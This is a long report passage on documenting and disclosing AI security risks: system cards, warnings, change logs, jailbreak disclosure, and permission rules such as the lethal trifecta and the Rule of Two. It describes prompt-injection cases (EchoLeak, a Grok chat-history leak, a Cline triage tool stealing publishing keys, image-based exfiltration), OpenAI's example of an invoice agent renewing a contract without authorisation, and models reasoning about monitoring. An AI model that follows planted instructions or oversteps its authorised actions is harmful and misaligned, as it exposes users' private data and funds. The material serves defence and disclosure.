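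However, the badge triggers the rule regardless of what the expert checked. The certificate that Scharowski and colleagues used has 35 criteria, 12 of them on security, such as encrypting data during transfer. An email assistant could encrypt every message and still forward the mailbox to a stranger because of a planted instruction. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who took it to mean "safe to connect to my email" would trust the assistant because of checks unrelated to this danger.

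A single word can have a similar effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI rated it as easier to use and more benevolent, but the two groups' judgments of specific driving scenarios did not differ significantly.

The name of a protective setting can also affect how careful people are. People who have Lockdown Mode on may become less careful about the files they give ChatGPT, although the setting doesn't stop those files from distorting an answer. A label that states the protection, such as "ChatGPT can't open live websites", is less likely to mislead because people don't have to guess what "lockdown" includes.

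### Cards and star ratings

People often ask for a simple rating. Bogucka and colleagues held focus groups with 12 people to design a one-page card on the risks and benefits of an AI system. One participant, a developer, wanted a star rating so that people could quickly see how safe a system was before buying it. The final card gave the system's risk category under the AI Act instead of stars, and listed its benefits, its risks with the measures against them, its data and a contact for problems.

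The researchers then tested the card with 235 people: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant wrote two emails, each recommending or opposing the use of a different system. They used a card for one email and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Members of the public | Full report | Card |
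|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the email (out of 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred it for the task | 30% | 70% |

This is some of the best evidence for short documents, because it measures what people produced as well as what they liked. But the graders rewarded emails that mentioned risks, countermeasures and benefits, which the card set out in sections. Writing a good email also doesn't show that someone would make a good decision. Some participants found the card too simple, so it still needs a link to the full report.

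Security labels for connected devices are the closest precedent for a star rating of security. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has run a four-level labelling scheme for products such as routers and cameras since 2020. The lowest level covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, while the highest also requires a laboratory to test whether the device withstands common attacks. The buyer sees only the level, but each level has a published meaning and the upper ones require outside testing, both of which OpenAI's label lacks.

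An AI agent is harder to rate this way. A camera does much the same job in every home, but an agent may be safe with access to a folder of recipes and dangerous with access to a mailbox. Its developer can also replace the model overnight. A rating would therefore have to apply to one feature and one version, and expire when either changed.

### A warning rewritten

Suppose a browser assistant asks for access to a person's email. Both warnings below are invented, but the first uses the kind of wording companies use.

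> Elevated security risk. This feature may expose you to prompt injection and other threats. Only continue if you understand the implications. You are responsible for all actions taken by the assistant.
>
> [Cancel] [Continue]

A better version would be:

> Let the assistant read your email?
>
> Anyone can send you an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. If it follows them, it could send your private messages to a stranger without you noticing. We block most of these attacks, but not all.
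>
> [Read only: it can't send anything or open websites]
>
> [Read and send: more useful, but riskier. Our standard warranty doesn't apply]
>
> [Don't connect]
>
> Always check the original email before you pay a bill or change bank details.
>
> How we tested this

The heading names the feature and the data, so the person knows what the decision is about. The next two sentences describe the attack and its result without the term "prompt injection", which a newcomer would have to look up. They also make clear that the person may not see the attack, so people know not to rely on spotting it. The company may write "most" only if its tests of this version support it, and the link at the end should lead to those tests, with their date and figures.

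The first button offers most people a useful assistant at a lower risk. The risk is lower only if the company blocks sending and web access in the software, because telling the model not to use them could fail under attack. The company also has to stop the assistant's answers from loading external images, since the EchoLeak attack exploited the way Copilot displayed its answers. The warranty appears next to the option it affects, where the person can still choose differently.

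The harm that remains in the read-only setting is a false summary, and the advice about bills addresses it. The advice consists of one specific check that an ordinary person can do when money is at stake.

Before using the new version, the company should test it by showing each warning to a random half of new users and counting how many choose each option. It could also send consenting testers a harmless fake invoice and record how many open the original email before paying.

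## Keeping the record current and deciding what to withhold

A security result can be out of date within weeks, unlike a model's licence or the description of its training data, which stay accurate for as long as the model exists. The result depends on the model, but also on what attackers know and on safeguards that the developer can change overnight. In August 2026, for example, a researcher reported a successful attack on a coding agent whose safeguards had stopped every attempt in a commissioned test. However, Willison later agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, the kind the test covered.

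### Why security results age

An AI system can become riskier without changing. If someone posts a new jailbreak online, other people can use it the same day, however long it took to develop. The attack success rate in the system card then understates the risk.

Developers also change systems without renaming them. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised the card's description of the safeguards that limit the model's use in developing advanced language models. Anthropic said the new safeguard switches to an Opus model when triggered. A customer who sent the same request before and after the change might have received answers from two different models, both under the name Fable 5.

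Tests also become outdated. Once nearly every model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. If two models each resist all 100 attacks in a test, either could still fail against up to about 3% of similar attacks, so one might be far easier to attack than the other.

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark in July for much the same reason. New tests can also saturate quickly. OpenAI introduced its automated GPT-Red tests in the GPT-5.6 card and already described the part on direct attacks as saturated in the Astra card.

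A saturated test can also make a worrying result hard to interpret. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

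Retiring a test can hide a decline in later models. GPT-5.5 had done worse than an earlier model on OpenAI's test of connections to other services, and without that test, customers can't see whether a later model declines in the same way. A developer could keep running old tests after each update and report only whether the result got worse. OpenAI already checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

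### What a change log should record

OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and had added six dated entries to its change log by the end of the month.

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained the limits of the alignment tests more fully; revised the section on models that reason about how OpenAI will grade or monitor them |
| September 22 | Corrected Astra's health results after finding a misconfigured test; added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; noted that it had updated some alignment tests |
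| September 29 | Added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

Anyone who quoted Astra's health scores before September 22 quoted wrong figures and can learn this from the log. But OpenAI left the old values out of the entry, so a reader can't tell how large the error was.

None of the entries revises Astra's figures for jailbreaks or prompt injection. Either the figures still held at the end of September or nobody had repeated the tests, and a customer can't tell which. A "last tested" date beside each security figure would solve this.

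Developers should also separate security changes from editorial ones. In the Fable 5 log, the new safeguard appears alongside corrected chart labels and a switch to American spelling. In the log for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic records correcting a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Such precision is welcome, but an administrator checking for changes in protection shouldn't have to read the whole log. Researchers at Red Hat have proposed a Hazard-Aware System Card with a separate section for fixed weaknesses.

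### From a researcher's report to a public notice

When someone finds a weakness after release, the response should go through six steps:

1. The finder reports the affected version, settings and surface, and how many attempts succeeded. The developer acknowledges the report.
2. The developer reproduces the attack.
3. The developer rates its severity and gives reasons.
4. The developer repairs the weakness and tests the repair, including against variants of the attack.
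5. The developer tells users what was at risk, for how long, and whether they need to do anything.
6. The developer adds a dated entry to the system card and corrects any figure that no longer holds.

The second step takes more care than it does with ordinary software, because an attack on an AI system may work only some of the time. In summer 2026, the security firm Adversa AI tried an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, about 20 times. According to Cyber Security News, roughly 40% of the attempts succeeded. A developer who tried such an attack once would have a 60% chance of seeing it fail, and might dismiss the report. If attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

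Checking a repair takes even more attempts. If a repair reduced an attack's success rate from 40% to 5%, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten attempts would all fail, and the developer could easily conclude that the attack no longer worked.

EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented example of the process. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft's security team. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had dealt with those too, and both companies made the flaw public on June 11.

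Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said that five months was on the "(very) high side". He said one reason was that this kind of flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

*Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) describes a leak that went differently. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise a malicious web page, and Grok could send the user's name, location, subscription plan and chat history to the attacker without warning. Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, 2026, and could still reproduce it on August 19.

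| | EchoLeak, 2025 | Grok data leak, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the developer | January | June 3 |
| Developer's response | Attempted a fix in April, then found further problems | Acknowledged the report; did not answer follow-ups on August 4 and 10 |
| State at publication | Fixed | Still working on August 19 |
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | None named |
| Known attacks on users | None | None reported |

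Adversa waited about 11 weeks, roughly half as long as Aim, so the delay alone doesn't make xAI look worse than Microsoft. But Microsoft was working on a repair, which gave Aim a reason to keep waiting, while xAI gave Adversa no timetable. Willison also quotes a researcher who had already published earlier weaknesses in Grok because xAI had closed the reports as "Informational".

According to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026), Adversa's researchers held back full details because xAI had not acted. Malwarebytes could still give users practical advice, such as removing any access to email and cloud storage that an assistant doesn't need.

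Without a detailed notice from the developer, users had to rely on other accounts of the leak, which disagree about what was taken. Paganini describes the theft of the full chat history, but Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* mentions only prompts from the current conversation. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also lists passwords. The passwords may come from another case, since Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions a separate attack that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password.

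A notice should also list what a repair does not cover. In July 2026, Willison described hidden instructions that Copilot for Word could copy from one document into the next. Microsoft had already had 144 days to respond, but no protection covered every form of the attack.

### Why vulnerability identifiers suit product flaws better

CVE numbers let researchers, administrators and security programs refer to the same software flaw. The system works best when the flaw is in a particular version of a product and a later version removes it.

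EchoLeak only partly fits this pattern. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and has a dash where the affected version should be, so an administrator can't compare the record with the version in use. The description is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention email, so an employee would learn little from it.

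The record also contains two severity ratings for the flaw: 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations agree that an attacker needed no account and could expose a lot of confidential information, but Microsoft also judged that the flaw affected something beyond the vulnerable component and let an attacker alter some data. The disagreement is understandable because it is hard to say where an assistant with access to mail and files ends and the rest of the system begins.

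In November 2026, GCVE still listed an EPSS score of 7% for a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had fixed for all users the year before. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and this score was higher than those of 94% of flaws. Such an estimate is useful for installed software, where many copies may remain unpatched, but not for a service that the developer repairs centrally.

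Even so, EchoLeak was clearly a flaw in one product, because an outsider could get data they had no right to see. What counts as a jailbreak, by contrast, depends on the developer's policy, which can change, as it did when Anthropic let Opus 5 users look for software vulnerabilities. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models at different rates, and a new classifier may make it work less often without stopping it.

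Adversa's technique exposed a user's data in Grok and got Google's Gemini to produce content that it normally refuses to give. Adversa did not formally report the Gemini result because Google's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks. According to Paganini, Adversa said that the technique's success against Gemini had dropped sharply since June, but Malwarebytes noted that Google had not fully fixed the flaw. A record with only the options "affected" and "fixed" can't show a partial fix. A useful entry for a jailbreak would list the models tested, the success rate for each, the severity rating and the date of the last test.

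### The dispute over how to report jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They described the following reporting channels in August 2026.

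| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid; researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing |
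| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons in the product | No acknowledgement, and nowhere to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply |
| Meta | None described | Excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme |

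Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the confidentiality agreements. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could privately warn others affected. Under the AI bounty agreements, a researcher may have to stay silent indefinitely. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is allowed to tell the other companies.

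They also criticise developers for grading reports against criteria that researchers can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood expert testing has a reason to rate a new jailbreak as minor. Anthropic's draft severity scale would help, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it.

They suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they don't show that any company ignored a report for this reason. A company with too few staff to handle reports would also fail to respond.

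Google objects to a disclosure programme on different grounds, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims have support. Anthropic quickly blocked the technique reported for Fable 5, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Developers should not refuse reports of particular jailbreaks just because preventing all jailbreaks is difficult.

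Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, and allow researchers to warn governments and other affected developers
- publish the criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and protections with other developers

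For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

The model for disclosing flaws in AI systems is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part.

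A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves, and developers that fund the clearinghouse could pressure it over its ratings. But at present, the developer alone decides how serious a jailbreak is and whether to disclose it. An outside body with published criteria would be an improvement even if developers funded it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Yet Anthropic's most open channel, for cybersecurity, pays nothing.

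### When publication helps defenders

A working attack is useful to people who couldn't have developed it themselves. The victims of a jailbreak are mostly third parties who can't protect themselves by changing a setting. Even after one developer fixes the flaw, the technique may still work on other models, including downloaded ones that nobody can update remotely.

Secrecy can also harm users. Copilot's customers were exposed to EchoLeak for months without knowing that they might want to restrict what Copilot could read. Secrecy can protect a company's reputation long after it stops protecting users, particularly when an agreement covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Other developers' systems may also have the same weakness, and Aim hoped that publishing EchoLeak would make those developers "wake up".

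A simple calculation helps show when each side is right. The expected exposure to a flaw is roughly the chance that attackers know of it, times the share of users still exposed, times the number of days until the repair. The figures below are invented.

| Choice | Chance that attackers know | Users still exposed | Days until repair | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 20% | 100% | 150 | 30 |
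| Warn users without giving the method | 30% | 70% | 100 | 21 |
| Publish the full attack | 100% | 60% | 60 | 36 |

The warning does best here because some users switch the feature off and the developer works faster under public pressure, even though attackers get a hint. The exposure from full publication would fall to 12, the lowest of the three, if it led to a repair within 20 days. It would rise to 90 if the developer ignored the publicity and took 150 days.

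The result also changes if criminals already use the attack. The chance that attackers know about it is then 100% in every row, and the exposures become 150, 70 and 36. Secrecy is by far the worst choice in that case, so evidence of real attacks is a strong reason to tell users immediately.

For a jailbreak, the share of people exposed stays near 100%, because the victims can't switch off a stranger's chatbot. Using that figure, secrecy and a warning each come to 30, and full publication comes to 60. A public warning about a jailbreak therefore helps mainly by making the developer act sooner. Users can do more with a warning about prompt injection, because they can disconnect a mailbox.

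### Child safety and the risk of pointing to weak models

A document that describes no attacks can still help offenders choose a model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for child sexual abuse material. A model card that describes child-safety measures helps well-meaning developers find a well-protected model, but offenders can also use it to find a poorly protected one.

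Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. Nine had a model or system card, but only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed evaluations of child safety and abuse material. The researchers caution that developers may have safeguards they haven't documented.

Kale and colleagues say that offenders work together to get around protections, so withholding information about a model's weaknesses may not hide much from them. It also leaves a school or a charity unable to choose a safer product. If only well-protected models have detailed cards, a blank card may suggest that a model is poorly protected. Writing the card also gives developers an occasion to check their safeguards before release. But Kale and colleagues point out that disclosure is effective only if a developer won't release a model without those safeguards.

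Success rates are harder to obtain here than for prompt injection, because US law forbids testers from deliberately generating such material. A card can still report whether the developer filtered the training data, whether the product checks requests and images, and which qualified organisation reviewed these measures. The developer should describe the gaps in detail only to people who can help close them.

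### What to publish and what to restrict

For most weaknesses, developers can publish what users need for a decision and restrict what an attacker needs for an attack.

| Information | Who should receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: version, surface, settings, safeguards and test date | Everyone | With the result |
| Attack success rates, with counts and number of tries | Everyone | With the result |
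| Severity and the reasons for it | Everyone | With the first notice |
| Advice, such as disconnecting a mailbox | Everyone | As soon as it would reduce the risk, even before a repair |
| General type of attack | Everyone | After the repair or an agreed deadline |
| Working prompts, hostile files and harmful answers | Affected developers, approved testers and public authorities | As soon as they can receive them securely |

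Gray Swan's prompt injection competition already came close to this. Outsiders could examine the method, and two government institutes could check the full data, while most of the working attacks stayed private.

Some figures fall between the two groups. A rate for browser use helps a customer decide whether to use the feature, but an attacker might learn exactly where to try from a rate for one narrow kind of request. The developer should report that narrow rate as part of a broader category until it has repaired the weakness.

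Restrictions also need a deadline that the developer can't extend alone. Otherwise a company could keep a flaw secret by never finishing the repair. Without revealing how the Grok leak worked, xAI could have warned users within days that summarising an unfamiliar web page might expose their chats, advised them not to do it, and given a date for its next update.

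## Deciding whether and how far to rely on the system

A property management company receives about 50,000 emails a year from tenants, repair firms and strangers. It wants an AI assistant to read them, summarise them and send replies. System cards, test results and advisories can inform this decision, but the company still has to settle how much the assistant may do on its own. It can work through seven steps:

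1. List what the system can read, reach and do.
2. Find the published attack success rate for the same surface, version and safeguards.
3. Adjust that rate for anything the test left out.
4. Estimate the yearly loss.
5. Limit the system's access and estimate again.
6. Decide whether to use the system freely, use it with approvals, restrict its access or not use it.
7. Set a date to review the decision.

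A person choosing a browser assistant at home can follow the same steps in a few minutes, mostly without the arithmetic.

### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine, since someone who trusts a machine may not have time to set it up.

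Trust in a machine should match what the machine can do. When people trust it too much, they misuse it by relying on it when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When people trust a machine too little, they give up its benefits, as paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. A company that bans every AI assistant after reading about one attack may be giving up benefits in the same way.

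Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a manager hears only that "a small percentage" of attacks succeed against each of two assistants, when the rates are 0.5% and 8%, the manager's trust will have poor resolution, because attacks succeed 16 times as often against the second. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and time. The property company therefore needs more than a single yes or no for the whole product. It may have good reason to trust the assistant with summaries of repair requests but not with changes to bank details, and it should reconsider when the developer replaces the model.

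They also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (whether people use it as its designers intended). An attack success rate is evidence of performance. A fixed rule that blocks outgoing mail concerns process, and Anthropic's advice to keep its browser agent away from financial accounts concerns purpose. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. For example, a company that relies only on a test result has no other reason to trust the system if the next result is worse.

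### What a security statement can promise

Calling a system "trustworthy" doesn't specify what it is trusted to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that all trust in AI concerns a contract, which is a stated or implied commitment about how the system will behave. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. Under this definition, someone who has never heard of planted instructions doesn't trust an assistant to resist them, because they don't know they are taking that risk.

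Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a model's predictions because its interface looks good. Making the predictions worse would not change this user's mind, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. A buyer can apply the same test to a decision. If the company would have chosen the same settings had the published attack success rate been 8% instead of 0.5%, the evidence did not affect its choice.

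Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on test results is really trust in the test. It is justified only if the test cases resemble the situations the user will face and a good result means that the system can keep the contract. They consider data from actual use the most representative evidence of ordinary accuracy. Such data is weaker evidence of security, because a year without security failures may only mean that nobody attacked.

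Security statements differ greatly in the commitments they contain. The wordings below are invented, except for the test result, which Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 used in a browser.

| Statement | What would break it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Industry-leading security" | Nothing definite | No usable contract |
| "None of 1,290 attempts succeeded in our test" | Proof that the report was wrong | Evidence about similar attacks, but no promise |
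| "In this configuration, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed" | A fair new test with a clearly higher rate | A rate, which a single incident does not disprove |
| "The assistant cannot email anyone outside your approved list" | One such email | A fixed limit |
| "We retest after every model change and report the result within 14 days" | A missed test or a late report | A commitment about the developer's conduct |

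No developer can currently credibly promise that its assistant will never follow a planted instruction. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier considers prevention impossible in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A buyer should therefore look for the rate at which attacks succeed under stated conditions, and for fixed limits on the assistant where that rate leaves too much uncertainty.

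### Listing access and choosing a figure

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three terms that are useful for the first step. An agent's "reachable surface" is everything it can read, change or contact. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible while the controls are working. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can bring about before someone or something independent has to decide.

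The property company's assistant can read all incoming and past mail and the tenants' files, which include bank details and copies of passports. It can also open links, load images, send email and edit the tenant database. The worst it could do without a person making another decision is to send the passport copies to a stranger, or to write to every tenant with a new account number for the rent.

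Writing this down also shows where a control covers less than it seems to. Even if an employee must approve each outgoing message, the assistant has still read the sensitive files, and OpenAI warns that the data may get out by another permitted route. Permissions can also allow an action nobody asked for. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be permitted, but the company never authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

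The published rate has to match this list. VentureBeat reports that, with extended thinking on, safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, so a buyer who used the wrong figure would be off by a factor of 63. If nobody has published a figure for an email assistant, the company has to use one for another surface and treat it as a guess.

No formula corrects a rate for what a test left out, but some adjustments are reasonable:

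- If no attack succeeded, use the upper bound instead of zero. For the 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5, that is 2.3%.
- If the company won't have the same safeguards, use the rate without them.
- If an attacker can keep trying, use the share of scenarios broken instead of the share of attempts that succeeded.
- If the figure comes from another surface, an older model or a fixed set of attacks, repeat the estimate with a much worse rate.

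### A worked estimate

The expected yearly loss is

items read × share carrying a relevant attack × success rate × loss per successful attack

A relevant attack is one that could make this assistant do something harmful to this company or its tenants. Ordinary spam does not count.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emails read from outside the company | 50,000 a year | Assumption; the company could count them |
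| Share carrying a relevant attack | 1 in 10,000 | Assumption; hardly any data |
| Success rate per attack | 0.5% | Assumption; stands for a good published figure |
| Success rate after a pessimistic adjustment | 8% | Assumption |
| Loss per successful attack | $20,000 | Assumption; includes losses to tenants |

At these values, the company receives five hostile emails a year. If 0.5% of them succeed, it should expect 0.025 successful attacks a year, or one every 40 years, and a yearly loss of $500 (0.025 × $20,000). If 8% succeed, it should expect 0.4 successful attacks and a loss of $8,000 a year.

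The share of hostile emails deserves at least as much attention as the attack success rate, because developers spend months measuring the success rate while the company can only guess the share. Dividing and multiplying that guess by ten gives the following yearly losses.

| Share of emails that are hostile (assumption) | Hostile emails a year | Loss at 0.5% success | Loss at 8% success |
|---|---|---|---|
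| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $50 | $800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $500 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $5,000 | $80,000 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the hostile share changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the success rate. An assistant with a lower attack success rate can still be riskier than another if it reads mail from a public address while the other reads mail only from known customers.

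The company can calculate what share of emails would have to be hostile for the expected loss to equal the assistant's savings, instead of guessing the actual share. If the assistant saves $15,000 a year and 0.5% of attacks succeed, the break-even share is about 1 in 330 emails, or roughly three a week. Such a high share seems unlikely for a small company, so the assistant looks worthwhile even though nobody knows the true number. If 8% of attacks succeed, the break-even share falls to about 1 in 5,300, or nine hostile emails a year, and the company would have much less reason to be confident.

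The next step is to estimate the effect of limiting access. In this example, we assume that stopping the assistant from sending email or changing records costs $3,000 a year in staff time. We also assume that the loss per successful attack falls by 90%, to $2,000, because an attack can still produce a false summary. The restriction then saves $450 a year if 0.5% of attacks succeed and $7,200 if 8% do. Only the second saving exceeds the cost of the restriction. On expected loss alone, the company should restrict the assistant only if it doubts the 0.5% figure or expects far more than five attacks a year.

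### Where the estimate fails

Attackers choose their targets by what they can gain, but the formula holds the rate of hostile emails fixed whatever the target is worth. If an attacker gains the full $20,000 from each success, an email with a 0.5% chance of working is worth $100 to the sender and costs almost nothing to send. Someone who learned that the company's assistant could change bank details might send 100 different versions. That would raise the number of hostile emails that year from 5 to 105, and the expected loss from $500 to $10,500. Last year's share of hostile mail is therefore a poor forecast after a company gives its assistant more valuable powers.

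Losses can also happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies like this one use the same assistant. If attacks on them were independent, about 25 companies would suffer a loss in a typical year, and the developer or an insurer could plan for that. But the companies share a model, so a text that works on one may well work on the rest. The average loss could still be $500 per company per year, but with no losses for 39 years and then $20,000 at each of the 1,000 companies in the next, $20 million in total. A single company faces the same problem on a smaller scale if one mass email reaches the assistants of 40 employees.

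An attack in early 2026 shows how one text can affect many people. Willison describes how Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI tool to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its project page. A researcher, Adnan Khan, found that instructions in a report's title could make the tool run commands. The tool had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, but it shared stored files with the process that did, so an attacker could use it to steal the keys. Cline did not act promptly on Khan's warning, and someone published a compromised version of the product. That version only installed another, unwanted agent on users' computers, but it could have done far worse, and the affected users had never used the sorting tool. The self-copying instructions found in Copilot for Word could likewise spread from document to document without further work by the attacker.

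Averages also mislead when a loss cannot be undone. A 2.5% yearly chance of losing $20,000 and a 0.025% yearly chance of losing $2 million both have an expected cost of $500 a year. The company could pay the smaller sum out of a year's profit, but the larger one might put it out of business. Some losses can't be reversed with money at all, such as the secrecy of a leaked passport copy. The company should assess how likely such losses are separately from delayed replies and wrong appointments, and ask whether it can make them impossible.

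### Rules for combining permissions

Some rules of thumb avoid the calculation by considering only what the system can do. In the best known, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises never combining the three conditions that made EchoLeak possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison doubts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. He adds that developers usually fix reported leaks by blocking the way data gets out, but can't do this for a user who connects tools from different companies.

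Besides sending email, an assistant can leak data in ways that are easy to overlook, such as requesting a web address, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Willison reports that the email assistant Superhuman could be made to submit the contents of dozens of sensitive emails to an attacker's Google Form, because it was allowed to load images from Google's document site. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could write to its own user's inbox without approval, and images in those messages could pass data to an outside server when the user opened the messages. Data can therefore leak even if an assistant can send messages only to its own user.

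The rule's main drawback is that it forbids the combination many people want an assistant for. An email assistant, for example, reads private mail, some of it from strangers, and sends replies. The rule also addresses only data theft. An attacker could still do damage without sending anything out, for example by making the property company's assistant delete a tenant's record.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the last condition. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

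- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The property company has the following options.

| Kept | Restricted | Cost to the company | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
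| A and B | The assistant drafts replies, and an employee sends them | Staff time; slower answers | False summaries; approval out of habit |
| A and C | The assistant sees no tenant files or past mail | It can't answer most tenants' questions | It can still send harmful messages to outsiders |
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from known senders | New tenants and strangers have to wait | A known sender may forward hostile text or lose control of an account |

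The first option suits the company best because it keeps the summaries and most of the time saved on writing. Willison also thinks that, of his three conditions, the route for sending data out is the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful.

An agent can switch between pairs during a task. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or pointless. It also warns that a design may satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta adds that the rule does not prevent less serious results, such as misinformation in an answer.

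In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the Rule of Two for covering harmful changes as well as stolen data. He later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without any private data. Adding an exception for that pair would fix the problem but make the rule less simple.

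Both rules also treat a model that follows one planted instruction in three the same as a model that follows one in 1,000. This is a drawback as models improve, because it rules out uses where the remaining risk is small. But it also makes the rules useful, because the company can apply them without knowing the attack success rate or the share of content that is hostile, the inputs it knows least about.

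### Whether very low rates justify wider use

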